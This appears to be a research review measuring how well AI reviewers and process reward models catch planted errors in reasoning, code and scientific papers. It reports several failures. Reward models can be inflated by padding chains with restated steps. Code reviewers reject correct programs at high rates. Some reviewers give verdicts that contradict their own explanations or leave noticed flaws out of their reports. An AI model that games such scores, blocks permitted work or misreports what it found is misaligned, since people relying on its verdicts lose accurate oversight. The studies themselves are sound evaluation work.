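Defining the error types more than doubled the hit rate for omissions and added no false alarms. This looks like a real gain in sensitivity, but part of it may come from asking a clearer question. A missing premise is arguably neither a factual nor a logical error, so a reviewer that ignores one under the generic prompt may be answering correctly.

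The prompt that targets omissions is worse in most respects, because it makes the reviewer more willing to reject chains but less able to tell good reasoning from bad. The reviewer catches 11 percentage points more of the omissions, but its false alarms rise to half of all clean chains and it catches fewer contradictions.

The same weakness appears in tests of text-only reasoning. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step, and flagged at most 3.3% of intact solutions. One judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 2.0% of intact solutions, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 29.3% of those with an invented fact, which gives a d′ of 0.38 for deletions and 1.51 for inventions. So this judge didn't approve everything, but a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-3B, nearly did, answering "valid" for 148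 of 150 items.

These judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there. The paper points out that passing a solution with a missing step is therefore defensible if a reader can work out the step. Litvak's deleted disclosures present the same difficulty.

AI reviewers can also miss altered steps that contain nothing concrete to check. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini tended to catch altered steps that contained fractions, roots or equations. It more often accepted those written in procedural language such as "let" and "substitute", usually commenting that they followed directly.

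### Models trained to score steps

Developers also train models, called process reward models, to score each step instead of writing a review. They then use the scores to train other models. If the scores depend on anything besides correctness, those models may learn to write steps that score well but are wrong.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five such models with edits that should make no difference. They added sentences that restate earlier steps, swapped steps whose order doesn't matter, or inserted words such as "clearly" and "by definition". They planted an error in about half of the chains they generated, and used 4,687 chains in the test. Human annotators checked a sample and judged 11.3% of the reordered chains invalid, compared with 1% to 4% for the other edits. The team removed invalid chains before the main analysis.

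Restating earlier steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic. The tested models' score for a chain is the average over its steps. If *m* new steps join *k* old ones, the average changes by

*m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps).

Suppose a chain has three correct steps that each score 0.9 and a wrong one that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.7. Adding four harmless restatements that also score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8, so a user who accepts every chain above 0.75 now accepts this one with the same error.

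Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the most vulnerable to restatements, which raised its score by more than 10% on 47.6% of the chains. Math-Shepherd, an older model, reacted most to the order of steps. Swapping steps cut the correlation between its scores and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229. "Clearly" and similar words had little effect on any of the models.

Shihab and colleagues don't report hit and false-alarm rates, but a correlation *r* converts roughly into a d′ of

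2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²),

if correct and incorrect chains are equally common and their scores form equally wide bell curves. On those assumptions, reordering cuts Math-Shepherd's d′ from about 0.82 to 0.47. This is a loss of sensitivity. If every score had simply gone up by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed the same, and a fixed cutoff would just have become more lenient.

Restatements slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, but they also reduced the score's correlation with correctness by 0.128, so a developer who checked only for inflated scores would have missed the damage. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary small language model, was much less affected by all three edits when asked for a verdict on the whole chain, although small changes are also less likely to show in a yes-or-no verdict.

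### Finding bugs and inventing them

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer from OpenAI. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that caught such bugs. On code with natural errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

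CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. The team could adjust how strongly its method for choosing critiques favoured longer lists of problems, which included more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake, accepting buggy code and rejecting correct code, on over 700 short programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct and a buggy program. Five models read each task's description and one of its programs, then decided whether the program met the requirement without running it.

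Each model did this with three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate, in percent. (Jin and Chen call a false alarm a "false negative".)

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
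|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |
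| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |

Every model rejected a lot of correct code, and rejected more when it had to supply a fix than when it gave only a verdict. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

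The rates for HumanEval give these values of d′ and c, after the usual correction for rates of 0% or 100%:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | d′ 2.55, c −0.65 | d′ 2.53, c −1.48 | d′ 2.13, c −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | d′ 2.55, c −0.65 | d′ 2.57, c −0.88 | d′ 2.72, c −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | d′ 2.00, c −0.35 | d′ 2.16, c −0.35 | d′ 1.98, c −0.58 |
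| Mistral Small 3.1 | d′ 1.83, c −0.56 | d′ 1.53, c −0.28 | d′ 1.66, c −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | d′ 0.76, c −0.56 | d′ 0.38, c −1.29 | d′ 0.53, c −1.26 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are indistinguishable with the shortest prompt. When the prompt also requires an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o's threshold drops about three times as far as Claude's. The changes in d′ are too small to be very informative for either model, especially GPT-4o, which has no misses with the longer prompts, so its d′ depends partly on the correction for zero counts. Llama also rejects readily, but its d′ is below 1 with every prompt, so changing its threshold would not make it a good reviewer.

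Asking for an explanation makes a model stricter, perhaps because a request for faults and repairs suggests that the code has faults. More careful thought could be the cause only if the model reasons before it answers, since the prompts ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards.

Whatever the cause, the stricter threshold would reject many more correct programs in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy and GPT-4o's HumanEval rates held, it would catch about 98 of the buggy programs with the shortest prompt and reject 236 of the 900 correct ones. It would catch all 100 with the longest prompt but reject 659 correct programs.

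Some of the false alarms may come from the benchmarks themselves. MBPP's task descriptions are very short, and a model can read one differently from the person who wrote the official solution. This might be why, with the shortest prompt, Claude rejects more than twice as much correct code on MBPP as on HumanEval.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% the model asserted that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, and in 12% it misread the description. These explanations don't suggest that pickiness about style is the main problem.

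Correct rejections also often came with the wrong diagnosis. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o named the right type of bug in only 59% of the HumanEval programs it correctly rejected, and Claude did in 65%. Both models' explanations matched the bug's symptoms in 98% of cases, but the symptoms are broad categories such as "incorrect output", and almost any complaint about a buggy program will fit one of them. Counting only right-reason hits lowers GPT-4o's hit rate from 100% to about 59%.

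The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o had 61 such contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. Gemini had 147, and in 88% of them it accepted code while describing defects in it. GPT-4o's cases fit the idea that the longer prompts affected how readily it rejected code more than how it interpreted the code.

The five models are now old; the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. More recent models may well do better, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's many false alarms on clean backtests show that the problem hasn't gone away.

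### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen also tried to reduce the false alarms by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

- If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "accept".
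- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken working code, and the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

The average false-alarm rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Miss rates rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

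The filter does more than change the threshold. In the run used to test it, Llama's d′ on HumanEval rose from about 0.7 to 2.1, because running the program supplies evidence that the model didn't have.

However, that evidence comes partly from the same tests that the benchmark uses to define which programs are correct. Someone who has those tests can run them and skip the reviewer. Jin and Chen set out to study reviews where no tests exist. There, the filter would have to rely on tests that GPT-4o writes, and the results don't show how well it would work with those alone.

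## Results on research papers

Because a scientific paper can't be run like a program, a reviewer has to compare the abstract with the tables, redo sums, follow derivations and, for some claims, know what a cited paper found. The most complete test of these skills, by Zubeldia and colleagues, covers several kinds of error and includes clean copies.

### Twelve reviewers and 357 errors

The 30 preprints appeared in April and July 2026, after every tested model's training cut-off. Language models planted 177 errors in the astrophysics papers and 180 in the machine learning papers. Each error affects a citation, a number, the mathematics or something more general, and is meant to be subtle, clear or blatant. The examples below come from the astrophysics papers.

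| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A ratio in the abstract changes from 0.34 to 0.35 | The abstract mentions 140 galaxies instead of 14 |
| Mathematics | A sign flips in a minor term | 1/(1 − v²) becomes 1/√(1 − v²) |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says that computing costs grow steeply, but the results show that they barely grow |

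Some of the subtle edits hardly count as errors. A referee might well leave the one involving "affect" to the copy editor. Another removed "Schechter-like" from a description of a model, which made the sentence vaguer but not false. The automatic check on each edit confirmed that the text had changed and the paper still compiled, but it did not test whether the change introduced an error.

The twelve reviewers include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a short and a long prompt. The short prompt just asks for a referee report. The long one has almost 6,000 words of instructions on checking citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, taken from the team's own reviewer, Skepthical. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and got the same two prompts. The team also tried a 471-word checklist that names the four kinds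 of error and gives brief examples.

In the table, the first percentage is the hit rate and the second is the share of objections to clean copies that the judges called false.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: short | Checklist | Long | Machine learning: short | Checklist | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 8.7 | 68.9 / 17.1 | 61.3 / 3.4 | 63.9 / 9.2 | 76.1 / 21.4 | 81.1 / 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 1.0 | 52.5 / 19.3 | 53.3 / 5.2 | 43.9 / 5.9 | 65.9 / 10.9 | 72.2 / 11.5 |
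| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 7.0 | 20.9 / 27.3 | 37.3 / 5.6 | 11.1 / 3.5 | 48.9 / 21.4 | 51.1 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 / 7.4 | 53.1 / 16.7 | 61.0 / 3.5 | 34.4 / 7.4 | 66.7 / 12.0 | 73.3 / 6.8 |

With the short prompt, the best and worst of the three models are about 50 points apart in both fields. But these scores depend partly on which errors a model can find and partly on which it includes in a referee report. Gemini apparently treated most arithmetic slips as outside the scope of a report. On the machine learning papers, the checklist alone raised its hit rate from 11% to 49%.

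Tools helped only when the prompt got the model to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code caught fewer errors than a single call to the same model, because it only read the paper and wrote its report. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts over the astrophysics papers and caught 91% of the errors in numbers, compared with 79% for the single call. It never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

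Skepthical always downloads the cited papers that it checks. It caught 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other set-up caught more than 29%. It had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, apparently because the models can detect from memory when a paper in that field credits a method to the wrong source.

Overall, Skepthical caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning ones. Its lead on astrophysics is significant over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, but shrinks to an insignificant 1.7 points over GPT-5.5 with the checklist. Skepthical takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41 per paper, whereas a single call takes a minute or two and costs roughly 50 cents. Few of its objections were false (2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning), although the judging relied partly on Skepthical's own mathematics module.

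Hit rates generally rose with severity. Among reviewers that found more than a handful of errors, the average hit rate rose from 22% for subtle citation errors in machine learning papers to 52% for blatant ones, and from 55% to 64% for mathematical errors. Each reviewer kept the same prompt throughout, so this is some evidence that reviewers respond to the strength of the signs of an error rather than objecting at a fixed rate. General errors didn't follow this pattern, with hit rates of 71%, 45% and 81% in order of increasing severity, because the "subtle" ones include typos, which are easier to spot than a method that doesn't match its results.

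Each damaged copy had four errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error distracted reviewers from the others. Reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. It is still unknown whether they would catch a larger share if each paper had only one error.

### Ability, threshold and attention

The share of false objections is a poor guide to whether the longer prompts made the models better at finding errors or only more likely to object. On the machine learning papers, the share rose even though the long prompt cut the number of GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9.

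This happened because the long prompt changed the kind of objection the systems raised. It roughly halved the number of general objections, and the judges called only about 3% of general objections false. Objections to mathematics are much less reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges called 30% of them false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. False objections to mathematics made up half of all false objections. Nobody compared these verdicts with a mathematician's, so the 67% could partly reflect mistakes by the software that checks the equations.

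GPT-5.5's hit rate rose from 64% to 81% while its false objections fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per clean paper. A lower threshold for objecting should have produced more false objections, so this looks like a gain in ability. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between 12 and 9 false objections in total could easily be chance.

The share of objections that are false can't settle the question, even with far more papers. To calculate d′, testers need the share of sound items that a reviewer flags, and a paper doesn't contain a fixed number of items. Nine wrong objections by GPT-5.5 in the clean papers would give a false-alarm rate of 1.8% if it considered 500 sound statements, but 0.18% if it considered 5,000. The share of objections that are false depends on how many real flaws the "clean" papers contain. In a perfect paper every objection is false, so that share is 100% whether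 a reviewer makes one objection or fifty.

The checklist seems to have lowered GPT-5.5's threshold for objecting to mathematics. On astrophysics papers, it raised the model's hit rate for mathematical errors from 74% to 91%, but it also doubled the share of all objections that were false, mostly through objections to mathematics. The long prompt reduced the hit rate for mathematical errors to 76% and the share of false objections to 3%.

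Claude Opus 4.7's results look more like a change in ability. On astrophysics papers, its hit rate was about the same with both prompts, but its false share was 19% with the checklist and 5% with the long prompt. The long prompt therefore led to fewer false objections without more missed errors, unless the model raised almost four times as many objections in total. On machine learning papers, the false share barely changed, so the benefit may not be general.

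The prompts also changed which types of error the models found. On astrophysics papers, the checklist raised Gemini's hit rate for mathematical errors from 2% to 41% but lowered its hit rate for general errors from 27% to 11%. Claude Code's hit rate rose from 19% to 71% for mathematical errors and fell from 44% to 33% for general errors. If the checklist had only made the models more willing to object, both rates would have risen. A single threshold therefore cannot describe how readily an AI reviewer reports errors in papers, and a prompt that names the types of error in a benchmark will inflate the reviewer's score on that benchmark.

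### Why hit rates range from 27% to 81%

Other tests give very different results. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses 713 machine learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a central claim. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 conference papers with more than ten errors each. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tests a small AI reviewer of the same name on 115 papers with flawed reasoning.

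| Test | Reviewer's task | What counts as a hit | Best hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | List up to ten passages with errors | Quoting an affected passage | 39.1% (GPT-5) |
| Tu and colleagues | List the errors | Describing the planted error | 62% (GPT-5) |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Comment on passages | Flagging the altered passage | 71.6% (GPT-5.5 in a tool called OpenAIReview) |
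| Zubeldia and colleagues | Write a referee report, with or without detailed instructions | Identifying the planted error | 70.6% (Skepthical, astrophysics), 81.1% (GPT-5.5, machine learning) |
| Fang and colleagues | Write a review | Mentioning the error among the weaknesses | 27% (ProReviewer) |

Better models explain part of the spread, as GPT-5 is an older model than GPT-5.5. But the tests also differ in almost everything else.

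Xi and colleagues kept only planted errors that were hard to find. After a model planted an error in a paper, they told a fresh copy of the same model that one of the paper's claims was broken, and discarded the error if the copy found it. After this and other filters, only about 5% of GPT-5's planted errors remained. GPT-5 then found 31% of its own remaining errors and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of that gap comes from the filter, since GPT-5 had already missed its own errors once. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found a smaller share of GPT-5's errors (16%, against 25% of Gemini's), so GPT-5's errors may also be harder to find.

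The number of passages counted matters just as much. GPT-5 found 9.0% of the errors when only the first passage on its list counted, 19.2% when the first three counted, and 39.1% when the first ten did. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15.7% with three passages but only 19.8% with ten, because it typically listed just four. GPT-5 found one planted error for every 22 passages it listed and Gemini found one for every 19, so GPT-5's big lead with ten comes mainly from listing more passages.

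Tu and colleagues found that limiting how many errors a model can report can change which model finds more of the planted ones. One experiment used single sections of papers, with about one error each. When each model could report only one error, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 48% of the planted errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 46%. With no limit, Gemini found 75% and Claude 82%, but the share of reported errors that matched a planted one fell from 54% to 27% for Gemini and from 51% to 21% for Claude. Some of the unmatched reports may be right.

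AI reviewers also caught more errors when they read a paper in parts instead of all at once. GPT-5 caught 51% of the errors in Tu and colleagues' full papers in a single pass, and 62% when it went section by section with a summary of the whole paper. OpenAIReview, which checks one passage at a time against the neighbouring text and a running summary, raised GPT-5.5's hit rate from 60% with a single prompt to 72%. The biggest gains were on errors such as faulty reasoning, where the evidence can be many pages apart.

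The studies also set different tasks. Xi and colleagues asked for errors because Liu and Shah had found in 2023 that GPT-4 did better when asked for errors than when asked to review the whole paper. Fang and colleagues asked for reviews, which also have to cover strengths, clarity and missing experiments, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

The matching rule can also favour a reviewer. Xi and colleagues require only a quotation from the right place, so a reviewer that quotes an altered sentence for an unrelated reason still gets credit. Their automatic matching applies this rule accurately. On cases where two people agreed, it recognised 62 of 63 hits and wrongly credited 6 of 190 misses.

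A model that does well on one benchmark can do very badly on another. Tu and colleagues trained a small model, based on Qwen3-14B, on thousands of planted errors. It found 57% of the errors in their single sections, and 64% of its reports matched a planted error, far better than the larger models managed. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran the trained model on their 30 preprints, it caught fewer than 3% of the errors. Length can't be the whole explanation, because their multi-step pipeline splits papers into parts. The small model may cope badly with that pipeline, or it may have mostly learned to recognise the kinds of error in its training data.

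### Reviews of undamaged papers

FLAWS, Fang and colleagues' error test and the planted-error part of *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* calculate hit rates only from papers with planted errors. This leaves false alarms uncounted and makes the hits themselves less certain. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 makes about 19 comments per paper. Some may address the altered passage by chance, or criticise a claim there that the reviewer would also have criticised in the original. Testers could measure this by having the reviewer assess the original papers too and counting the comments that would be scored as finding the planted error.

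*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also includes a comparison that is closer to a test with controls. It compares the number of comments on highly regarded and poorly regarded conference papers, classified by citations, awards, acceptance decisions and review scores. GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made an average of 15.8 comments on highly regarded papers and 22.2 on poorly regarded ones. The poorly regarded paper got more comments in 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. This is the AUC with the number of comments as the trouble score.

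Grok 4.1 Fast separated the groups almost as well, at 80%, with only 2.2 and 6.8 comments. GPT-5.5 comments far more readily, which may partly explain its lead on planted errors, 72% against 53%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results are a stronger hint that longer reviews aren't always more discerning. With a single prompt, it made 3.7 comments per paper and got 80% of the pairs right. In OpenAIReview, it made about 13 comments per paper and got 60% right, even though its hit rate on planted errors rose from 31% to 56%. A lower threshold for commenting would explain the extra hits but not the drop in accuracy on the pairs, which suggests that the additional comments mostly didn't help in judging quality. The 80% is probably a bit lucky, since DeepSeek was the best of six models with that prompt. Papers can also do badly for reasons other than errors, such as a dull topic.

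In the same study, users of an online version of OpenAIReview voted on its comments. They gave 1.44 likes for every dislike, so about 59% of the votes were positive. Their main complaints were false positives and nitpicks. The 41% of votes that were negative isn't an estimate of the share of false comments, because the voters were self-selected and an author may dislike a correct comment. But that many dislikes makes it hard to believe that false alarms are a negligible problem.

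Tu and colleagues added an explicit search for errors and an analysis of novelty to an ordinary AI reviewer, and scored the reviews of both original and damaged papers. Their results look more like a change in strictness than the team suggests. The table gives the average overall scores out of 10 for originals and for copies that GPT-5 had damaged.

| Reviewer | Originals | Damaged copies | Gap |
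|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | 8.20 | 7.78 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error search | 6.81 | 6.31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 7.27 | 6.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, with error search | 6.93 | 6.45 | 0.48 |

Gemini's scores for undamaged papers fell by 1.4 points, while the gap between its scores for undamaged and damaged papers hardly changed. GPT-5's gap shrank. These scores support Tu and colleagues' description of the new reviews as stricter, but not as more discriminative. However, sensitivity also depends on how much scores vary from paper to paper, which the average gap doesn't measure. In a separate check on 50 conference submissions, the rank correlation between GPT-5's scores and human reviewers' scores rose only from 0.12 to 0.14.

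### Noticing an error and reporting it

Fang and colleagues took their damaged papers from the earlier experiment that compared harmful edits with harmless ones. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered 133 papers, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a result that the experiments didn't support. The harmless edits changed things like the spelling or the position of the tables.

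The researchers compared the review of each altered paper with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. They didn't check whether a review mentioned the flaw. They tested reviewers built on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and other models of the time. None of these reviewers reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any measure.

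To show that the method works, Dycke and Gurevych included an artificial reviewer that paraphrases an old review, adds a comment about the planted flaw and lowers the score. The method detected the change on all three measures. But this is an easy case, because the rest of the review stays the same. Real reviews changed substantially even after harmless edits. Only 27% to 57% of the points made in the original review or the new one appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. If a review named the planted flaw in one sentence, the method could miss the effect among the other changes.

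Fang and colleagues checked whether the text of each review named the flaws. ProReviewer, which has 8 billion parameters, named 27% of them. Three other methods running on a model about 50 times as large named 15% to 21%, and the weakest of the small trained reviewers named 2%. So some AI reviewers report these flaws. Dycke and Gurevych's null result might also reflect the older models they tested.

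ProReviewer keeps a log as it reads, which shows what it noticed. The log lists the paper's claims, each marked as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, along with open questions and notes. ProReviewer later writes a review whose points must cite entries in the log.

Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed errors of each of three kinds. When the planted error was an altered result, ProReviewer had often failed to compare the changed number with the table. Reversed causes were also hard to catch because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible. In 44% of the missed overstated conclusions, ProReviewer recorded the problem in its log but left it out of the review. In one case, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion went beyond the results, but the review listed only missing baselines and too few ablations (experiments that remove one component at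 a time).

These figures give a rough estimate of how much ProReviewer noticed. It reported 27% of the flawed conclusions and missed 73%. If it had logged 44% of the missed ones, it noticed about

0.27 + 0.73 × 0.44 ≈ 59%

of them, and reported fewer than half of those it noticed. With only 50 misses examined, the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 69%. Something similar happened in Jin and Chen's code tests, where Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted programs while describing defects in them.

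In these cases, ProReviewer spotted the error but didn't report it, so a test that scores only the final review counts the error as missed. ProReviewer could presumably raise its hit rate by including more log entries in the review, without reading the paper any better, but it would also pass on more of the log's mistakes. Two experts checked 172 entries that reviews had cited and found 87% faithful to the paper, but the entries that ProReviewer left out may be less reliable. Dycke and Gurevych's data include the undamaged originals, so running ProReviewer on those would show how many sound conclusions it also marks as weak.

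## What shifts the threshold when the work stays the same

A reviewer that notices a flaw still has to decide whether to report it, and that decision can depend on things other than the work. To study these influences, researchers keep the work and the evidence fixed and vary the context, such as the instructions, the earlier conversation or a colleague's opinion. They test the reviewer on the same flawed and correct items in each context, which makes c comparable across contexts, and check whether c or d′ changes.

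A reviewer should adjust its threshold when it learns how much harm mistakes cause or how common flaws are. But a remark that accompanies good and bad work equally often gives no information about the work's quality, so it should change neither c nor d′.

### Claims of careful checking

For *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. Le Sel meets all three requirements, while Chateau West is too expensive. The reviewer sees the candidates, some review excerpts and an AI assistant's recommendation of one or the other, then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

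The assistant's account of how it checked the requirements came in four versions, from no account to one that also claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement. In the flawed items, this was the requirement the restaurant failed. The same templates produced the accounts for right and wrong recommendations, so an account's length did not indicate whether the recommendation was right. Five models made 4,551 usable judgments. The table pools their results for the half of the test in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described.

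| Account of checking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Each requirement in turn | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Claims of careful checking made the reviewers reject more good work rather than accept more bad work. In about 98% of the hits, the reviewers named the requirement that the restaurant actually failed, so the high hit rate isn't just the result of rejecting nearly everything.

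The effect came mostly from three open models. The table gives their false-alarm rates with no account and with the fullest one.

| Reviewer | Unlabeled excerpts: none | Fullest | Labeled excerpts: none | Fullest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30% with unlabeled excerpts and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. Neither trend was statistically significant.

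Labeling each excerpt with its restaurant reduced false alarms a lot, but they still rose with the length of the account. The labels also add evidence. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether a complaint about an $80 meal concerns the recommended restaurant, so some of its doubt is reasonable. The reviewer raised this problem in about 60% of the false alarms on unlabeled excerpts and in none of those on labeled ones. About half of the false alarms that remained with labels were rejections because no review confirmed that some requirement was met.

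The pooled d′ hides a problem with Qwen3-Next. Each model judged 57 flawed recommendations per condition, so after the usual correction for perfect scores, its hit rate can't count as more than 99.1%. With false alarms at 96%, Qwen's d′ is then about 0.7 however well it can tell the restaurants apart, down from 2.2 without an account. The data therefore can't show whether the account only lowered its threshold or also reduced its sensitivity. Gemma's results are clearer because its c fell from −0.61 to −1.29 while its d′, calculated from the published c and false-alarm rates, rose slightly from about 1.9 to 2.2.

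Qwen's stated confidence also didn't help identify its wrong rejections. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. Gemma's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected one, so a user could at least send its less confident rejections to a person.

Chen and colleagues also calculate how the extra strictness changes the number of errors. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, moving from no account to a detailed one prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. This ratio is uncertain because it rests on about four misses in the actual test. If only a tenth of the recommendations were flawed, a miss would have to be about 135 times as harmful.

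In every task, the reviewer could see the evidence that disproved the wrong recommendation. The experiment therefore does not test whether a convincing account would make a reviewer more likely to miss a well-hidden error.

### Telling the reviewer what mistakes cost

A user who knows how bad each kind of mistake is could say so in the prompt. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tried this with four AI code reviewers in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They collected 360 software issues, each with one proposed fix that had passed its tests and one that had failed. Each reviewer gave a probability that the fix would fail and then accepted or rejected it. One prompt said both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Another said accepting a failing fix was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, so the reviewer should reject at a failure probability of about 9% or more.

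The higher cost should lower the cutoff but not change the probability, since the code is the same. But the stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 points on average. Much of this is ordinary variation between runs. Beyond that variation, they moved by 2 to 7 points, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the movement could have been zero.

More worryingly, in a separate controlled comparison, three of the four reviewers stated a lower chance of failure, by 7 to 10 points on average, when the penalty for failure was higher. This partly cancels the effect of the stricter cutoff. All four reviewers lost more than they would have by rejecting every fix. GPT-5.5 did worst, and its losses imply that it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing fixes.

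Three of the reviewers followed the cutoff in 88% to 98% of their answers, so the main problem was the probabilities. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same cutoff to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, all four reviewers' losses fell to about the level of rejecting everything. It therefore seems safer to ask for a probability without mentioning costs and let a program apply the cutoff. But the reviewers still aren't good enough for the job, because at a ten-to-one cost their probabilities justified accepting almost nothing.

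### Earlier work in the same conversation

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether a reviewer's previous task affects its next verdict. They used 465 correct and 929 flawed ProcessBench solutions and three open models. In some runs, the conversation began with the model checking a different solution and then writing a corrected version. In a control condition, it began with the model restating a problem in its own words, at about the same length. The review request that followed was identical in every condition.

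The earlier repair job reduced false alarms for all three models and all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. With the main wording, the reduction was 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B and 8.8 for Ministral 3 14B. Jin and Chen found the opposite effect when they asked for a verdict and a fix in the same answer, so the direction of the shift may depend on whether the repair is already finished or requested along with the verdict.

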